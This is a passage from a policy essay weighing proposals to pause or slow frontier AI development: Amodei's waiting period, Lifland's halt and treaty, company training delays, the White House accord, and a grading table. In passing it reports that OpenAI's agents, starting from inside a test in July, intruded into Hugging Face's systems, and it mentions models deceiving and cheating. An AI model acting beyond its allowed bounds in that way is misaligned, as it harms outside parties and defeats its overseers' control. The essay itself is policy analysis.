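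METR's estimate also has weaknesses. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

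The result still surprised people who follow AI closely. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

### From pausing to pacing

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of July 28, 2026, asked for the means to slow AI development if necessary but did not ask anyone to stop, as Nolan reported. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI itself also endorsed the idea. Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that if companies and governments don't prepare in advance, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

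On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed to slow down in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where competition law gets in the way.
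3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei made clear that pacing does not mean halting training.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of each new model, submit it to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. The other two principles deal directly with speed.

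One proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could use a significantly more capable model for safety work but not to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it keeps the loop of models improving models from speeding up out of control while people study the new model.

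A 90-day wait does not delay the next model by 90 days, because researchers can keep working with the old one. Suppose the new model would let them work s times as fast as the old model does. In a wait of w days, they do work that would have taken w/s days with the new model, so the time lost is:

w − w/s = w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model would double the speed of research, a wait of 60 to 90 days sets research back by 30 to 45 days. If the model would speed research up by only 10 percent, the setback is about five to eight days. The rule therefore slows research most when self-improvement is strongest, as it should.

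The second principle about speed would stop companies from training or using models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he proposes no specific levels and would let an agency set them. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Biologists faced a similar choice between listing forbidden viruses and forbidding dangerous results. Inspectors can measure computing power, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Limits based on capability are closer to what people fear, though they require someone to judge whether safety has kept up.

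### Would a pause in 2023 have been wasted?

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because nobody could explain what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. He writes that studying them to learn about aligning dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

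This argument is sound for research on the models themselves, because in 2023 there was little of the relevant behavior to study. For example, researchers need to observe an agent cheating to find out why it does so.

But a pause could have been useful for preparing safeguards. Under the 2023 letter's proposal, companies and outside experts would have used the six months to write shared safety protocols. Governments could also have hired evaluators and worked out how to track chips. None of this required a more capable model. The Asilomar biologists likewise made plans for weakened bacteria before anyone had made a dangerous organism.

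Slowing down also became more expensive in the meantime, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts. By July 2026, about 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, and its new shareholders benefit if it grows. Amodei's reason for waiting is a good defence of continuing to train models in 2023, but it does little to excuse reaching 2026 without a tested way to slow down.

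The argument can also be repeated indefinitely, because researchers can learn something from each model that they could not learn from the previous one. If current models really are an almost endless source of insight, researchers could spend the next year studying them without training a stronger one. Amodei could correctly reply that safety methods that work on today's models may fail on better ones, but the same will be true of every future model.

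### What companies have paused

Besides its pauses in training, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU.

Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker adds that releases will resume when Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day ban on using each new model that advances the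 frontier to help build future models, except in safety work.

Anthropic has plans for the time it gains by delaying its next model. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

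These measures probably delay dangerous AI very little. Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate each one's effect on two milestones: AI that can take over AI research completely, and AI that can do nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay to AI that automates AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
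| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimates the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, though he thinks the model underestimates it slightly. Anthropic's other research continues during those weeks. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume the waiting period applies to every small improvement. By these estimates, even the 90-day wait gains less than half of the year or two Amodei hopes for. The training delay may still be worthwhile for security, since nobody can take back a stolen model.

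Google has kept releasing frontier models, including four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Companies do not always copy a rival's restraint, although OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators.

### What governments have done

On September 29, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the process, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord also doesn't limit how fast the companies can develop AI.

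Trump has rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China has too, and that its leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's September proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have at least taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

The US Congress that takes office in January 2027 may be more willing to act. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin notes that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks a bill could get the 60 votes it usually needs to pass the Senate, but that it would be very hard to get the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto. He expects narrower measures, such as protecting models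 from theft, to have a better chance.

As of early December, no government had required a frontier company to stop or slow its training, and the nonprofits had filed their lawsuit seeking a freeze only weeks earlier.

### The case for a full halt

Lifland supports most of Amodei's measures but thinks they are much too weak. He expects that nobody will learn within a year or two how to make superintelligent AI reliably safe. Getting the risk very low would take many years, and America's lead over China is much shorter, so he concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing the race.

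Some politicians also want to ban the most dangerous work. After the September essay, Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban makes sense only to people who think nobody will ever build such a system safely, or that nobody should build one at all.

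Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. His first reason would not apply to a pause that China joined. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Amodei said at Davos in January that he would prefer one, so it is hard to tell whether he has changed his mind or assumes China would refuse.

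The case for a halt is strongest for people who think that the risk is high and that safety research lowers it slowly. Its weakest point is that the United States might pause first and fail to bring China to an agreement. The United States would then have lost part of its lead and gained only the safety work done during the pause.

### Regulatory capture and marketing

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, alleged regulatory capture within hours of Amodei's November essay, according to Freedom Bunker. He argued that the biggest companies would write the rules and that only companies able to afford large legal teams could comply. He also objected that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off.

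Amodei's plan has some protection against regulatory capture. It covers only frontier companies, keeps their ordinary legal liability for harm, and lets states pass stricter laws. A company that wanted easy rules would be more likely to ask for immunity and a ban on state laws. But a small company would come under the rules as soon as it reached the frontier and began to threaten the leaders. Le Pogam's point about officials is also fair. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, and a real law would need to add published standards and a right of appeal.

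Others doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. In June, when the company called for a way to pause, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Sceptics can also point to the timing of Amodei's September essay, which he published while preparing to sell shares. METR found that his company was accelerating during the same period. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent on the day he announced the training delay. The rise may have had other causes, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

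A company can have selfish reasons for proposing a good rule. The important questions are whether the rule would constrain the company when obeying it goes against the company's interests, and whether outsiders could tell. The early evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic let METR examine sensitive data and publish an unflattering conclusion, then redacted most of the best evidence. Mowshowitz reports that AI companies are not giving embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

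### The fear of losing to China

"Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said when he announced the accord. If the winner would gain lasting power over everyone else, even a short delay could be dangerous.

Amodei puts America's lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. If Lifland is right that a waiting period would delay AI that does most office work by 3.5 to 5 months, and Chinese companies did not slow down at all, the lead would shrink to between 1 and 8.5 months. The United States would therefore probably keep a lead after the waiting period, but a year-long halt would eliminate it.

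If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from American models. Amodei wants to stop them from training their models on the output of American ones, and to keep advanced chips out of China. Theft matters even more, and Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American models. If it is, the American lead is much smaller than it looks, and racing does not protect it. Better security would make a slowdown safer, and people who oppose a slowdown have just as much reason to want it.

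### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations take a long time to adopt new methods. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They say such policies are hard to enforce, concentrate power, and leave everyone else unprepared if a model leaks. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source. Governments could protect whistleblowers, help defenders find software flaws before attackers do, and require companies to report incidents. Developers could limit what an AI agent can access.

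Resilience has the advantage of protecting against unforeseen dangers and unregulated developers. In July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems without relying on OpenAI to notice its own mistake, about a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

Slow adoption would not protect against an attack like July's, which began inside a test. METR's finding does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since faster progress on well-specified tasks may not speed up change in hospitals or law firms. But it means defenders may have less time to prepare for each new ability. Neither resilience nor trial and error can replace restriction when the first failure would be irreversible.

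People can both slow AI development and make society more resilient. After the July attack, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the world might have to slow development to give society time to strengthen its defences.

### Grading the proposals

The table grades how well each proposal answers the six questions that anyone designing a pause has to settle. "Clear" means people could apply the answer as written, "partly" means the answer leaves out something important, and "no" means the proposal gives no usable answer. The grades do not measure how likely a proposal is to be adopted.

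| Proposal | What stops | Who stops | Trigger | Use of the time | Checking | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Partly | Clear | Clear | Partly | No | Partly |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Partly | Partly | Clear | No | No | Partly |
| Lifland's halt, followed by a treaty | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Partly | Partly |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
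| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Partly | Clear | Partly | Clear | Clear | No |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Partly | Clear | Partly | Clear | Clear | Clear |

"Pacing the Frontier" gets the lowest grades because it calls for building the means to slow AI development but not for using them. Its request for preparation is sensible, and would have been just as sensible in 2023.

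Lifland's proposed halt has the most complete terms for stopping. It gets only "partly" for checking because nobody has tried to track chips on the scale a treaty would need. It also gets "partly" for ending because people will disagree about when they know enough to build superintelligence safely. The halt depends on two governments that have both rejected much milder proposals.

The waiting period has the clearest ending, and one company is already trying a short version. The proposal's main gap is that it applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make ten small improvements, none significant by itself, and never have to wait. Lawmakers could close that gap by comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait, so that small improvements add up. They would also have to distinguish safety work, which is exempt, from research that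 makes models both safer and more capable.

Anthropic's training delay has a weaker condition for ending than the law Amodei proposes, because the company itself will decide in January whether it has made enough progress. The flu researchers drew criticism for deciding themselves to end their pause in 2013. Anthropic could avoid the same criticism by writing down what it has to achieve and letting its embedded evaluators decide whether it has done so.
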